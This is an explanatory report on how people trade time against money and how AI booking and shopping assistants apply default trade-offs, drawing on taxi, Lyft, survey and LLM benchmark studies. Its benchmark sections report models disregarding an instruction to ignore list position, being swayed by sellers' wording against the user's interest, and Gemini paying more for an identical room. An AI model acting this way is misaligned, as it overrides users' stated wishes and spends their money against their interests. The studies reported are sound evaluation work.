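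The model attributes a stronger dislike of waiting at eight in the morning to the time of day if everyone shares it, and to the rider if one person minds waiting more than others do at the same hour and in the same areas, consistently across trips. The weight on a dollar also has a personal part, but otherwise varies only between working hours and other hours, partly because employers may pay for daytime trips. For riders with few trips, the estimates rely more on data from the rest of the population, and the model assumes that personal parts follow a bell curve across riders.

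The average value of time was $13.21 an hour in the paper's introduction and $14.05 in its detailed results. The top quarter of riders valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter, and most of the variation came from lasting differences between riders rather than from when or where they rode. The table gives average values in dollars an hour, with riders split at the median by how strongly they react to price and to waiting.

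| Reaction to price / to waiting | Midnight–6 am | 6–9 am | 10 am–2 pm | 3–6 pm | 7 pm–midnight | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All riders | 14.14 | 15.89 | 16.09 | 13.90 | 12.50 | 14.05 |
| Strong / strong | 13.67 | 16.84 | 17.17 | 14.92 | 13.36 | 14.66 |
| Strong / weak | 4.08 | 6.67 | 7.03 | 5.21 | 3.68 | 4.91 |
| Weak / strong | 21.30 | 25.39 | 25.91 | 23.11 | 19.88 | 22.76 |
| Weak / weak | 19.27 | 12.04 | 12.15 | 11.07 | 15.71 | 13.85 |

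The average amount riders would pay to save an hour varies by less than $4 over the day, but it differs by up to $18 between groups of riders. Riders who react strongly to price and weakly to waiting would pay about 80 cents to save ten minutes, while those with the opposite pattern would pay about $3.80. Fares average about $9, so this difference is enough to change which taxi an assistant should order, though the loss from one wrong order is small.

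Riders who react strongly to both price and waiting have almost the same value of time as riders who react weakly to both. But if every daytime bid rose by 1%, the strong reactors would take about 7.4% fewer rides and the weak reactors only 2% fewer. An assistant can treat the two groups alike when choosing between two taxis, but it has to distinguish them when choosing between a taxi and the tram.

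The researchers don't regard $13.21 as universal, as Dizikes (2025) notes in *If time is money, here's one way consumers value it*. Taxi riders aren't typical even of Prague. In a survey by the platform, they reported an average wage of $15.23 an hour, while the city's average was $9.15.

### Random waits on Lyft

A lasting difference between riders may still come from their situations. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, point out that an earlier version of the Prague model accounts for a few categories of place and hour, then attributes any remaining variation to the rider. Someone who takes taxis only when running late would therefore look like someone who always hates waiting. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for each rider averages over urgent and relaxed trips.

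Goldszmidt and colleagues used a randomised experiment to estimate how much riders value their time. For eight weeks in 2015–16, the ride-hailing company Lyft randomly gave some riders in nine US cities longer waits, some higher or lower prices, and some a combination. It lengthened a wait by removing the nearest drivers from that rider's queue. A 10% longer wait, or about 18 seconds, put off as many riders as a fare about 10 cents higher. Before rounding, this values riders' time at $19.38 an hour, about three-quarters of the average wage after tax.

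The value of time also varied with the situation. It was above $24 in weekday rush hours, and $26.56 in snow compared with $19.04 in dry weather. A 1% higher price reduced requests by about 0.4% among business users and 0.6% among others, presumably because employers pay for some of the business rides. Lyft didn't randomise the hour, the weather or the type of account, so these differences may partly reflect who was travelling.

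In a second experiment, in 2017, Lyft varied only the waits. A 1% longer wait put off more than 12 times as many people when the wait was ten minutes as when it was one minute. If every minute mattered equally, the ratio should have been roughly ten. A fixed dollar value per hour would therefore be an approximation even if people did not differ.

The Lyft figures are averages, so they can't show how far individuals differ. The Prague model can, but it relies on more assumptions. Both studies are also about waiting for a car. Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that a minute of waiting is worth the same as a minute of riding, and say that nobody has tested this in an experiment. People may value hours on a plane, with a seat and a film, differently from either.

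### Patience, risk and wishes for AI

For a non-refundable room or an annual subscription, attitudes to risk and delay matter more than the value of an hour. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured both attitudes through the Global Preference Survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked five questions offering an imaginary payment today or a larger one in 12 months, adjusting the later payment after each answer to estimate the amount at which the person would have no preference. For risk, they offered a sure payment or an even chance of winning a fixed prize or nothing. The researchers combined these answers with people's ratings of their own patience and willingness to take risks. They had chosen both kinds of question because the answers best predicted choices in experiments with real money.

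Differences between countries account for 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9% of the variation in risk-taking. Two people from the same country therefore differ in patience almost as much, on average, as two people picked from anywhere in the world. Some of the variation within countries must be noise from a short survey, which largely cancels out in national averages, so the true share due to country is probably higher. But the answers aren't only noise, since patient people were more likely to save and risk-takers were more likely to be self-employed. A default that varied only by country would miss most of these differences. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, a later review by Becker, Borner and colleagues, also reports pronounced differences within societies and evidence that culture transmits them.

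Some people also generally favour time over money, or the reverse. Ashley Whillans and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who tend to put time first were happier, and that income didn't explain the link. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that an assistant could make its users happier by buying them faster flights.

People also disagree about how the assistant itself should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the 1,500 participants in PRISM wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other wish in more than 23%. Differences in what people mentioned are weak evidence of disagreement, because they wrote only a few sentences and may have wanted things they left out. The stronger evidence is that some people opposed what others wanted. Of those who mentioned whether AI should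 seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Even among people who wanted truthfulness, some meant expert consensus and others meant a willingness to voice unpopular views.

### Four reasons for the same choice

Four travellers each book flight A, accepting six more hours of travel to save $120. The first enjoys long flights because nobody can phone. The second would rather pay for flight B but has only $350 until payday. The third has nowhere to be until the following evening. The fourth misread 20 hours as 12. Their reasons are taste, budget, circumstance and mistake, but an assistant that sees only the purchases will conclude that all four value an hour at less than $20.

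Whether to respect a choice and whether to learn from it are separate decisions. A reasonable standard for respecting a choice is that the person would stand by it if they knew the facts, and that they bear most of any harm it causes. The first three travellers meet both conditions. The fourth fails the first condition, so before booking, the assistant should point out the 20 hours. A preference for saving money by lying to an insurer fails the second, because someone else bears the loss.

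How much the assistant should learn from a choice depends on how long the reason for it will last. The first traveller will probably want long flights next year too. The second may want B next week, and the third will want B as soon as there is a meeting to get to. If the assistant applies the same low value of time to all their future trips, it will mistake a temporary shortage of money or a free afternoon for a lasting preference.

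### The claim that tastes are alike

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. They defended this as a research strategy, since an economist who attributes a puzzling choice to taste has no reason to look for a hidden cost or constraint. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls tastes intractable but indispensable for explaining and judging markets.

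In this argument, the price of a ride includes the burden of waiting as well as the fare. That burden is greater for someone who loses pay by arriving late or who is standing in snow. Much of the Lyft evidence fits, since riders valued their time more in bad weather, during rush hours and in cities with higher wages.

Income could explain why the Prague riders valued their time so differently, so they may not be the counterexample they appear to be. They chose among bids on the same app, and large differences remained after the model allowed for place and hour, but the model doesn't include riders' incomes. If every rider valued an hour at their own wage, the top quarter would have to earn about 3.5 times as much as the bottom quarter, which is quite possible among taxi passengers in a capital city.

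Income is a weaker explanation for why riders who react strongly to price differ in how much they value their time. The average value of time is $14.66 for those who mind waiting a lot and $4.91 for those who don't. If a higher income only made each dollar matter less, people who react to price about equally should have similar values of time, so something besides the importance of a dollar must differ between these riders. That could be taste, but it could also be small children, a strict boss or the lack of a warm place to wait.

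An assistant can book today's flight without settling this dispute, because the $10 user and the $120 user need different flights even if Stigler and Becker are right. Their claim would support a shared objective only in the sense of one formula that takes each user's income, savings, deadlines and surroundings as inputs. An assistant built this way would need far more information about its users than one that estimated their value of time from past bookings, but it could adjust as soon as someone got a pay rise, without waiting for them to make new choices.

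### When a low income produces a low value of time

Suppose the $10 user values an hour at $10 because they earn little. There is still a strong case for booking flight A. The $120 it saves may pay for a week's food, and the user knows what bills are coming, while the assistant may not. If the assistant booked B because it judged their time to be worth more, the user would have a better journey but less money for things they need more.

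But following such choices can also entrench a disadvantage. A commuter might take a slow bus because they can't find an extra $90 at the start of the month for a rail pass that would save them 30 hours. Their choice seems to imply that they value an hour at less than $3. An assistant that learns this rate will stop suggesting faster routes, perhaps long after the commuter could afford them. If the assistant looked for a way to pay for the pass weekly, the commuter might well buy it. That would help them more than recording the low rate, without overriding anything they want.

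The case for deference also weakens when something other than the user's own money is at stake. A person's value of time is a guide to spending that person's money, but it is a poor measure of how much their time matters. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and an assistant company can get only one of its clients onto the earliest replacement. If it always gives the seat to the client with the highest value of time, poorer clients will come last.

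Answers to surveys of patience and risk can also reflect people's circumstances rather than their tastes. Someone who can't pay the rent may choose money today over a larger sum later, however patient they are by temperament. Falk and colleagues scaled the payments to the median household income in each country, but not to each respondent's own income. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of the later review, notes that wealthier people within a country are often more willing to take risks. An assistant that treats a poor user's caution as taste may keep buying them insurance that they would drop if they had savings.

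### Aspirations and paternalism

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should serve people's aspirations rather than the preferences their behaviour reveals. People say they want accurate answers but reward flattering ones, and they scroll late into the night although they value sleep. Some preferences are also sensible adaptations to bad institutions. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people say that getting a job through personal connections is common. Each applicant has good reason to use connections, but an assistant that helped everyone do so would make it even harder to get a job without them.

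Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge AI by whether it solves the user's problem, not by whether the user approves, and to hold it to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, they would let it adapt to people's values wherever no external benchmark makes one side right. A preference for cheaper, slower flights seems to qualify, because no benchmark determines what an hour is worth. Taking a slow flight also harms nobody else, unlike taking a job through connections.

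Their argument is therefore strongest when a user's choices conflict with the user's own goals. Someone might say they want more evenings with their children, then keep booking flights that land at midnight to save $30. If only the result counts, the assistant should intervene.

An anti-paternalist would reply that the assistant has no authority to decide which of these is the real preference. Saying that one wants more evenings at home costs nothing, but the earlier flight costs $30 each time. An assistant that sides with the aspiration spends the user's money on its own judgement of what the user really wants, and people with little money can least afford that. Many people also dislike being steered. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, 18% of participants objected, unprompted, to AI that tries to influence users, and only 1% wanted it. Some wrote that it should "leave the decision to the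 human". But they were mostly thinking of opinions and bias, so their objections may not extend to a reminder about flight times.

Kazeev and Phan anticipate part of this reply. A system optimised only for outcomes would learn that lies can be useful, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients stick to it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no good outcome can override. That limit would stop an assistant from hiding the midnight flight, but the assistant could still openly refuse to book it, so honesty alone doesn't settle whether the user or the assistant decides.

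The disagreement shrinks if the user has settled the matter in advance. If someone tells the assistant "don't let me book late flights to save a few dollars", enforcing that instruction isn't troubling paternalism, provided they can withdraw it. Without such an instruction, the assistant can mention the conflict and then book what the user asks for.

### Data that would separate taste from constraint

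Seeing more purchases of the same kind won't show whether someone buys out of taste or constraint, because a lasting shortage of money can produce the same record as a lasting taste. Researchers, or the assistant itself, would have to see what the person buys when one of the possible reasons changes.

| What changes | If the user then chooses differently, the old choice probably reflected |
|---|---|
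| The user receives extra money | Budget |
| The user has a deadline, or no longer has one | Circumstance |
| The assistant shows the full cost and journey time clearly | A mistake |

If a person's choice stays the same under all three changes, it probably reflects taste, or a constraint that nobody thought to vary. Buchholz and colleagues took a step towards the second test by separating out trips due to end near the start of an hour, which are more likely to involve a deadline. For the first test, researchers could link ride records to incomes and follow the same people through pay rises. Random cash grants would give stronger evidence, because a promotion may also bring longer hours and so make free time scarcer.

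Another approach is to take money out of the choice by offering riders a noisy car now or a quiet one in ten minutes at the same fare. If richer and poorer riders chose alike here but differently when a shorter wait cost more, budgets would probably explain the difference. If people with similar incomes and schedules still disagreed about the quiet car, that would be better evidence of taste than anything in the taxi bids.

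An assistant with access to a user's calendar and bank balance would already have much of this information, though a seller with the same access could use it to set that user's prices. The assistant could also ask whether the user would have booked the faster flight with an extra $500 in the bank. Asking is much cheaper than running an experiment, but the user can only guess what they would have done.

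## Whose trade-offs current assistants apply

Current assistants are accused of overriding users by applying their own exchange rate between money and time when they book without asking for the user's. This accusation can refer to three different failings, all of which could affect the traveller who values an hour at $10. If this traveller types only "book me a flight" and gets flight B, the assistant has applied a default that doesn't suit them. If they type "the cheapest one, please" and still get B, it has failed to follow a stated preference. If they mention that they are a student, and the assistant finds a 40-hour journey that costs $5 less than flight A, it has given a hint too much weight.

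An assistant that fails to follow a stated preference plainly overrides the user. An unsuitable default doesn't, because the user hasn't stated a preference, although being booked on B costs this traveller $60 either way. Hints are harder to judge. A student probably does place a low value on their time, and an assistant that ignored the hint would serve them worse. Acting on a hint overrides the user only when most people who fit the description would reject the result, as nearly every student would reject 20 extra hours of travel to save $5.

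### Hotel bookings for nobody in particular

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured the defaults of 28 language models from eight providers. The models completed 3,600 tasks, each offering two or three of 179 real New York hotels with their prices, star ratings, guest review scores and other details. The prompt told the model that it was booking a room for one night and asked it to pick an option, without mentioning a budget, a purpose or a user. In one task, a three-star hotel cost $148 and had a review score of 8.0 out of 10, while a four-star hotel cost $281 and scored 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel. Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the more expensive one.

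On identical tasks, the average room booked cost $247 a night with GPT-5.4 and $393 with Phi-4 Mini. These averages don't measure the models' trade-offs cleanly, because a model that chose at random would also book dearer rooms than a thrifty one. Kireyev therefore fitted a logit model to each language model's choices and read its exchange rate from the ratio of two weights:

dollars per review point = (weight on review score ÷ weight on log price) × 250

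Using the logarithm of price makes a 10% increase count equally at every price. A dollar then counts for less on an expensive room, so the exchange rate depends on the room's price. Kireyev calculated it at $250 a night.

Claude Haiku 4.5's weights on price and reviews are both about three times as large as those of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, which means Claude's choices follow these attributes much more closely. Dividing one weight by the other removes this difference, and the two models have almost the same exchange rate, $139 per point for Claude and $128 for Qwen.

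Most models are further apart. Among the 20 with reliable estimates, willingness to pay for one review point ranged from $68 for Google's Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. It was $107 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, $222 for its Mini version and $500 for its Nano version. A travel company that switches to a smaller model to save on computing could therefore raise its customers' hotel bills. How consistently a model chose did not predict whether it favoured price or quality. Many models also favoured certain brands. Of the 23 models whose choices depended on the hotels at all, 11 preferred each of five big chains to an independent hotel of similar price and quality, and seven still did after Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood.

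All 20 models valued reviews more highly than people seem to. Estimates of what one review point is worth range from about $2 to $22 in studies of how review scores affect hotel prices, and from nothing to $61 in studies of actual bookings. The median model valued a point at $269. Kireyev treats the comparison as a plausibility check, because hotel prices depend on supply as well as on what guests want, and nobody has collected human choices on the same tasks. Some guests might be happy with an assistant that pays $269 for a point, since 28% of the tourists in one survey that Kireyev reanalysed hardly responded to price.

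The gap may be smaller in assistants that reason before they choose, as many now do. The main tests allowed only a one-letter answer. When Kireyev let five of the models reason first, all five put a lower dollar value on each point: Phi-4 Mini fell from $1,020 to $147, GPT-5.4 Mini from $212 to $176, and Gemma2 9B from $70 to $37, which is within the human range. The order of the models stayed roughly the same. Kireyev didn't test agents that use tools or hold a conversation, and the strongest assistants now run on newer models than the ones tested.

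In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models shop in a mock online store called ACES, which displayed eight products in two rows of four. The prompt told the model to choose "what would work well for a typical person". Over 1,000 runs with the products in random positions, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold.

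Developers have since replaced these three models, so the sales figures are out of date. A model that buys for the same typical person every time has no reason to vary its choices, so the concentration of purchases isn't a mistake, though it would hurt real customers with unusual tastes. A finding about updates may be less dated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, one watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points and the most often chosen office lamp changed. A user happy with the old default would have got a different one without changing any settings.

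These results show that "one objective for all users" describes individual assistants better than the market as a whole. Users who don't state their preferences get their assistant's default weights, and the variation in these weights within the GPT-5.4 family suggests that developers don't set them deliberately. The prompts contained no user preferences, so none of the results shows a model overriding a user.

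### Selling an hour of the user's time

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured how little money six models would accept for a user's time. In their main scenario, the user has arrived at a prepaid appointment and can get a partial refund for waiting. The user has no other commitments that day, and the waiting room has snacks and a bathroom. The model must accept or decline on the user's behalf. Cedro and colleagues varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

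For a 60-minute wait, that amount was €0.20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, €0.96 with Llama 3.3, €1.82 with DeepSeek V3, €5.32 with GPT-4o, €7.95 with Mixtral and €11.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model had the same description of the user, so a free afternoon might justify a low price but can't justify a 55-fold difference between models.

The prices also changed with the wording and language of the request. When it was written in the first person, as a real user would write it, GPT-4o's price fell to €2.49 and Claude's to €6.74, while Gemini's rose to €1.19. Claude's price was €29.99 when the request was in Dutch, and Llama rejected every offer below €1,000 when it was in Chinese. A model whose price for an hour depends on such details doesn't have a stable default that a user could learn and correct. Some models also refused money for waiting zero minutes, which is a mistake however much a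 user values their time. Letting the models reason first reduced or removed that error in most of them.

These six models are also out of date, but He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) repeated the waiting question with newer ones in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*. They told each model which of 193 countries the user came from, offered between $1 and $25 for the hour, and tried three wordings. The table gives the average price at which each model accepted.

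| | Africa | South America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $1.60 | $2.70 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.00 | $3.70 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $6.50 | $5.50 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.80 | $16.10 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $15.40 | $16.20 | $18.50 |

Prices still vary widely between models. For a European user the highest price is about three times the lowest, and for an African user it is 15 times the lowest. The older and newer figures aren't directly comparable, because the $25 ceiling excludes any higher prices and the sets of models differ. Wording still matters for some models. Mistral Large 3 averaged between $9 and $18 across continents with two of the wordings, but with the third its price was $25 for users from every country. Prices from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed much less with the wording.

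Those two steady models seem to infer income from nationality. A country's average income accounts for more than 80% of the variation in their prices, compared with less than 40% for each of the others. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that an assistant can't observe what its user wants and has to rely on proxies such as prompts, past behaviour and demographic details. Nationality is a weak proxy for one person's exchange rate. GLM-5.2 would put the same low price on an hour of a Kenyan surgeon's time as on a street vendor's, unless the surgeon mentioned the job.

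He and colleagues take no position on which pattern is fair. Different prices can reflect real differences in wages and living costs, and a $3 refund buys more in some countries than in others. But anyone who knew how these models behave could offer smaller refunds to users in poorer countries and expect their assistants to accept.

### Preferences the user has stated

Assistants performed best when given explicit instructions. Allouah and colleagues told models to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, and arranged the shop so that only one product qualified. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never chose wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the wrong colour 3.8% of the time and made no other errors. The tests were easy, with eight products on one screen, but they don't suggest that assistants routinely disregard users' instructions.

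Models also responded to a preference that no single product satisfied. Adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" roughly tripled the weight on price for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and increased it almost sixfold for GPT-4.1. The same prompt told the models not to let a product's position on the page influence them, but they followed this instruction less well. Dividing the weight on position by the weight on price shows how much more expensive a product could be in the top row than in the bottom row and still sell equally well.

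| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for a typical person | +105% | +97% | +40% |
| The same, and ignore position | +80% | +75% | +23% |
| The same, and the user is price sensitive | +11% | +7% | −3% |

Position still affected the models' choices when they were told to ignore it. This is a failure to follow an instruction, and it is hard to imagine a user who would want the top row to matter. Once price became important, the top row was worth much less money, but a price-sensitive user could still pay 7% or 11% more for a product because of where the shop had put it. On a $400 washing machine, 7% is $28. The models were reading screenshots, but Allouah and colleagues also found position effects in plain lists of product data.

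Among newer models, the effect of list position varies. Five of the 28 models in PriceBench, all small open models, chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, regardless of price. Their users would get the trade-off of whoever ordered the list, and adding personal weights would not help, because these models hardly use weights. The other 23, including the GPT-5.4 family and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves, although some still favoured earlier or later listings.

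Sellers can also influence a model through the text of a listing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a cue such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the cues looked equally powerful, each winning at least 95% of choices, but their monetary value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. Most of the models were older, and GPT-4o was the main example.

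A statement that 10,000 customers bought a product may be real information, and many people would take it into account. The effect is harder to defend when only the wording changes and the facts stay the same, as with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". This kind of framing was one of the strongest cues in the study. If an assistant pays more for a product described the first way, the seller has shifted the weights it applies, against the interest of a user who didn't ask for this.

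A clear statement about money can weaken this sort of influence. In the ACES shop, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge offset a 64% price increase when GPT-4.1 was buying for a typical person, but only about 1% when the user was price sensitive. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure fell from 205% to 4%. Users who mention their budget may therefore get a cheaper product and also make their assistant harder for others to steer.

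### Hints that change too much

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, a smartphone for guests, access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails, and price, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$205 to US$410). The design came from a 2015 survey of human guests by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues, so each model's willingness to pay can be compared with the guests'.

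With no information about the user, the models valued terms and services more than the human guests did, and the harbour view less. The guests would pay an extra HK$771 for the view, while the models' values ranged from HK$116 to HK$511. The guests valued free cancellation at HK$122, compared with HK$439 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$712 for GPT-4o and HK$1,616 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are the older models here, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from 2026.

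Reusens and colleagues then described the user either as a student who wanted to travel the world "as budget-friendly as possible" or as someone on a business trip whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be "as comfortable as possible". The table shows each model's willingness to pay for club access, in Hong Kong dollars, alongside the survey's figures for all guests, leisure travellers and business travellers.

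| What the prompt said | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Student on a budget | −190 | 160 | always took the cheapest room | 411 |
| Employer pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 |

Human business travellers valued club access about 25% more than leisure travellers did. Describing the user as a business traveller multiplied the value Gemini assigned to it by 109. Three earlier bookings in which the user had always chosen the more expensive room raised the assigned value six- to tenfold, depending on the model.

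Gemini's HK$92,562 is the weight on club access divided by the weight on price, a ratio that grows without limit as the weight on price approaches zero. No room in the experiment cost more than HK$1,600 extra, so Gemini's choice at HK$92,562 was never tested, and it might well have refused the club at that price. Both this figure and GPT-4o's HK$12,730 mean that price hardly counted against the club within the range tested. Llama's negative value has a similar explanation. Llama chose the cheaper room for the student more than 95% of the time, which left few choices from which to estimate the effect of anything else.

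The prompts also contained more than hints. "As budget-friendly as possible" comes close to an instruction to minimise cost, and Gemini followed it. Because prices varied in steps of HK$400 (about US$51), the experiment can't show whether Gemini would also have given up breakfast and free cancellation to save a dollar. No one had told the human business travellers that their employers wanted them to be as comfortable as possible, and many of them probably had a spending limit. If the prompt had said only "the user is a student" or "the user is travelling for work", a similar result would have been much better evidence of exaggeration.

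When the prompt combined the business trip with the three expensive past bookings, Gemini's weight on price changed sign, so it favoured the more expensive of two otherwise identical rooms. It apparently treated the higher price as a sign of comfort. Neither an employee nor an employer gains from paying more for the same room, so this does count as overriding, even though the model was responding to the description.

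A hint about the user's preferences can also shift a model's choices in a direction the user may not have meant. In PriceBench, telling six models that they were booking for a "value-conscious" client made all of them pay more for review scores. GPT-5.4 Mini went from $212 to $427 per point, and Gemma3 27B from $209 to $632. The shift makes some sense if "value-conscious" means wanting a good hotel for the money, but a user who meant it as a polite word for "cheap" would get the opposite of what they wanted. "Price sensitive" worked as intended in the ACES shop, though with different models and products.

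Even when an assistant adjusts in the right direction after a hint about the user's preferences, it may not know how far to go. GPT-4.1 would accept a 64% higher price for an extra tenth of a star in average rating before it knew that its user was price sensitive, and about 5% afterwards. Some price-sensitive shoppers would be pleased with that change and others would think it went too far. The assistant can't tell which kind it is serving from the words "price sensitive", but it could from a figure such as "I'd pay $20 more for a clearly better one".

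### A test against users' own choices

The student, the business traveller and the price-sensitive shopper were not real users. The human data in these studies come from other people, who faced different choices, often years earlier. Reusens and colleagues use theirs only to help interpret the models' values, and Allouah and colleagues had no human baseline. Even matching an average would show little about how well an assistant serves individuals. An assistant that valued club access at exactly HK$437 for every guest would match the survey average and could still pick the wrong room for most of them.

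*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, and that the product a model selects doesn't measure how much a person benefits. It also describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that comes closer to measuring benefit. They had 2,012 people choose e-books, some with a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles, and then asked whether they would rather keep the book or take $1. People chose sponsored books much more often with the chatbot than with ordinary search placement, but they weren't significantly more likely to prefer the dollar. The sales alone suggest that the chatbot steered people against their interests. The choice between the book and $1 doesn't confirm that, though it may be too crude a measure to detect a small loss.

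*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies the related question of when an assistant may buy something without asking, using people's own judgements as the standard. Participants agreed only weakly with one another, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But each person's answers were predictable from their other answers, so the disagreement wasn't all noise. The paper recommends scoring permission separately from preference, because an assistant can find the right product and still overreach by buying it. Even an assistant with a perfect estimate of how much someone values their time could buy something without their permission.

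The missing test for trade-offs would begin with people choosing for themselves. Several hundred participants could each complete 30 hotel tasks, knowing that the researchers would select one task at random, book the room the participant had chosen in it and pay out the rest of a fixed budget in cash. Expensive rooms would cost the participants real money, which was never true for the models. Some weeks later, the participants would repeat a few tasks. If they make the same choice only 80% of the time, nobody should expect an assistant to match them more often than that.

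The assistant would then do the same tasks for each participant under three conditions: with no information about the person, with an instruction written in the person's own words, such as "nothing over $200 unless it's much nicer", and with an ordinary fact about them, such as their job or the reason for the trip. The researchers could estimate each participant's weights from that participant's choices and express every mismatch as a loss in dollars, as with the three flights.

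Each condition would test one of the three failings. Losses when the assistant has no information about the user would show how badly the default fits each participant. Bookings that broke a participant's written instruction would be clear cases of overriding. For hints, the study would compare the assistant's trade-offs with those of the people the hint describes. Suppose an assistant pays $100 for a review point when it knows nothing about the user and $2 once it learns that the user is a student, while the students in the study would pay $30 on average. The assistant has adjusted in the right direction but too far, and more than half of the students might have done better by not mentioning their studies.

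Kireyev has released the PriceBench tasks and code, so a hotel version would mainly need participants and money to pay for the rooms they win.

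## How well an assistant can find out what a person wants

An assistant can learn someone's exchange rate from what they write, what they have chosen before, or how they answer questions. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices imply a revealed preference. An instruction can cover situations the user has never faced, but it leaves out whatever the user didn't think to mention. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would never have picked from a list.

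### Past choices and written instructions

To compare the two kinds of evidence, Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would score the agent against these choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so careless choices or vague instructions could cost the participant money.

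| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Claude was right three percentage points more often with participants' choices than with their own instructions, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. The gap still matters because an agent that knew nothing about the participant was already right 65% of the time (first row), partly because nearly everyone agrees on the easy pairs. The instructions added only six points to that, and the choices nine. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, so Claude was probably using most of the information in those choices. Nobody faced exactly the same pair twice, so the experiment can't show how much of the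 remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency.

Two past choices were as useful to the agent as the instructions when they came from the harder pairs, which were more informative. Two easy pairs brought it only to 68%. The same should hold for flights, because a traveller who rejects a flight that is both slower and more expensive tells the assistant nothing about how much they would pay to save an hour.

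These results concern risk, and the lotteries had exact prizes and odds. A flight has more attributes than a lottery, which could make a preference harder to put into words and harder to infer from a few choices. But "I'd pay $40 to save an hour" is simpler than most descriptions of an attitude to risk. The ranking of the two methods might not hold for trade-offs between time and money.

### Why AI-written instructions closed the gap

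The third row of the table is evidence that text can convey a person's preferences. Claude saw the same 13 choices and the same guidance as a participant, wrote a description of that person's preferences, and passed it to a fresh agent that never saw the choices. That agent did about as well as the one that was given the choices. Ellis and Huang conclude that informative instructions exist but people struggle to write them.

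The human instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. An instruction like "take the highest prize if the chance is good" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a good chance, which is the trade-off it needed to learn.

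Claude based its descriptions only on the participants' choices, so their success doesn't show that participants knew more about themselves than they wrote. Some may have had no rule in mind until they saw the lotteries. The results also depend on which model writes the descriptions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than the participants' own, at 71%, but GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's descriptions. One advantage of giving an assistant a written summary of past choices instead of the raw list is that the user can read and correct the summary.

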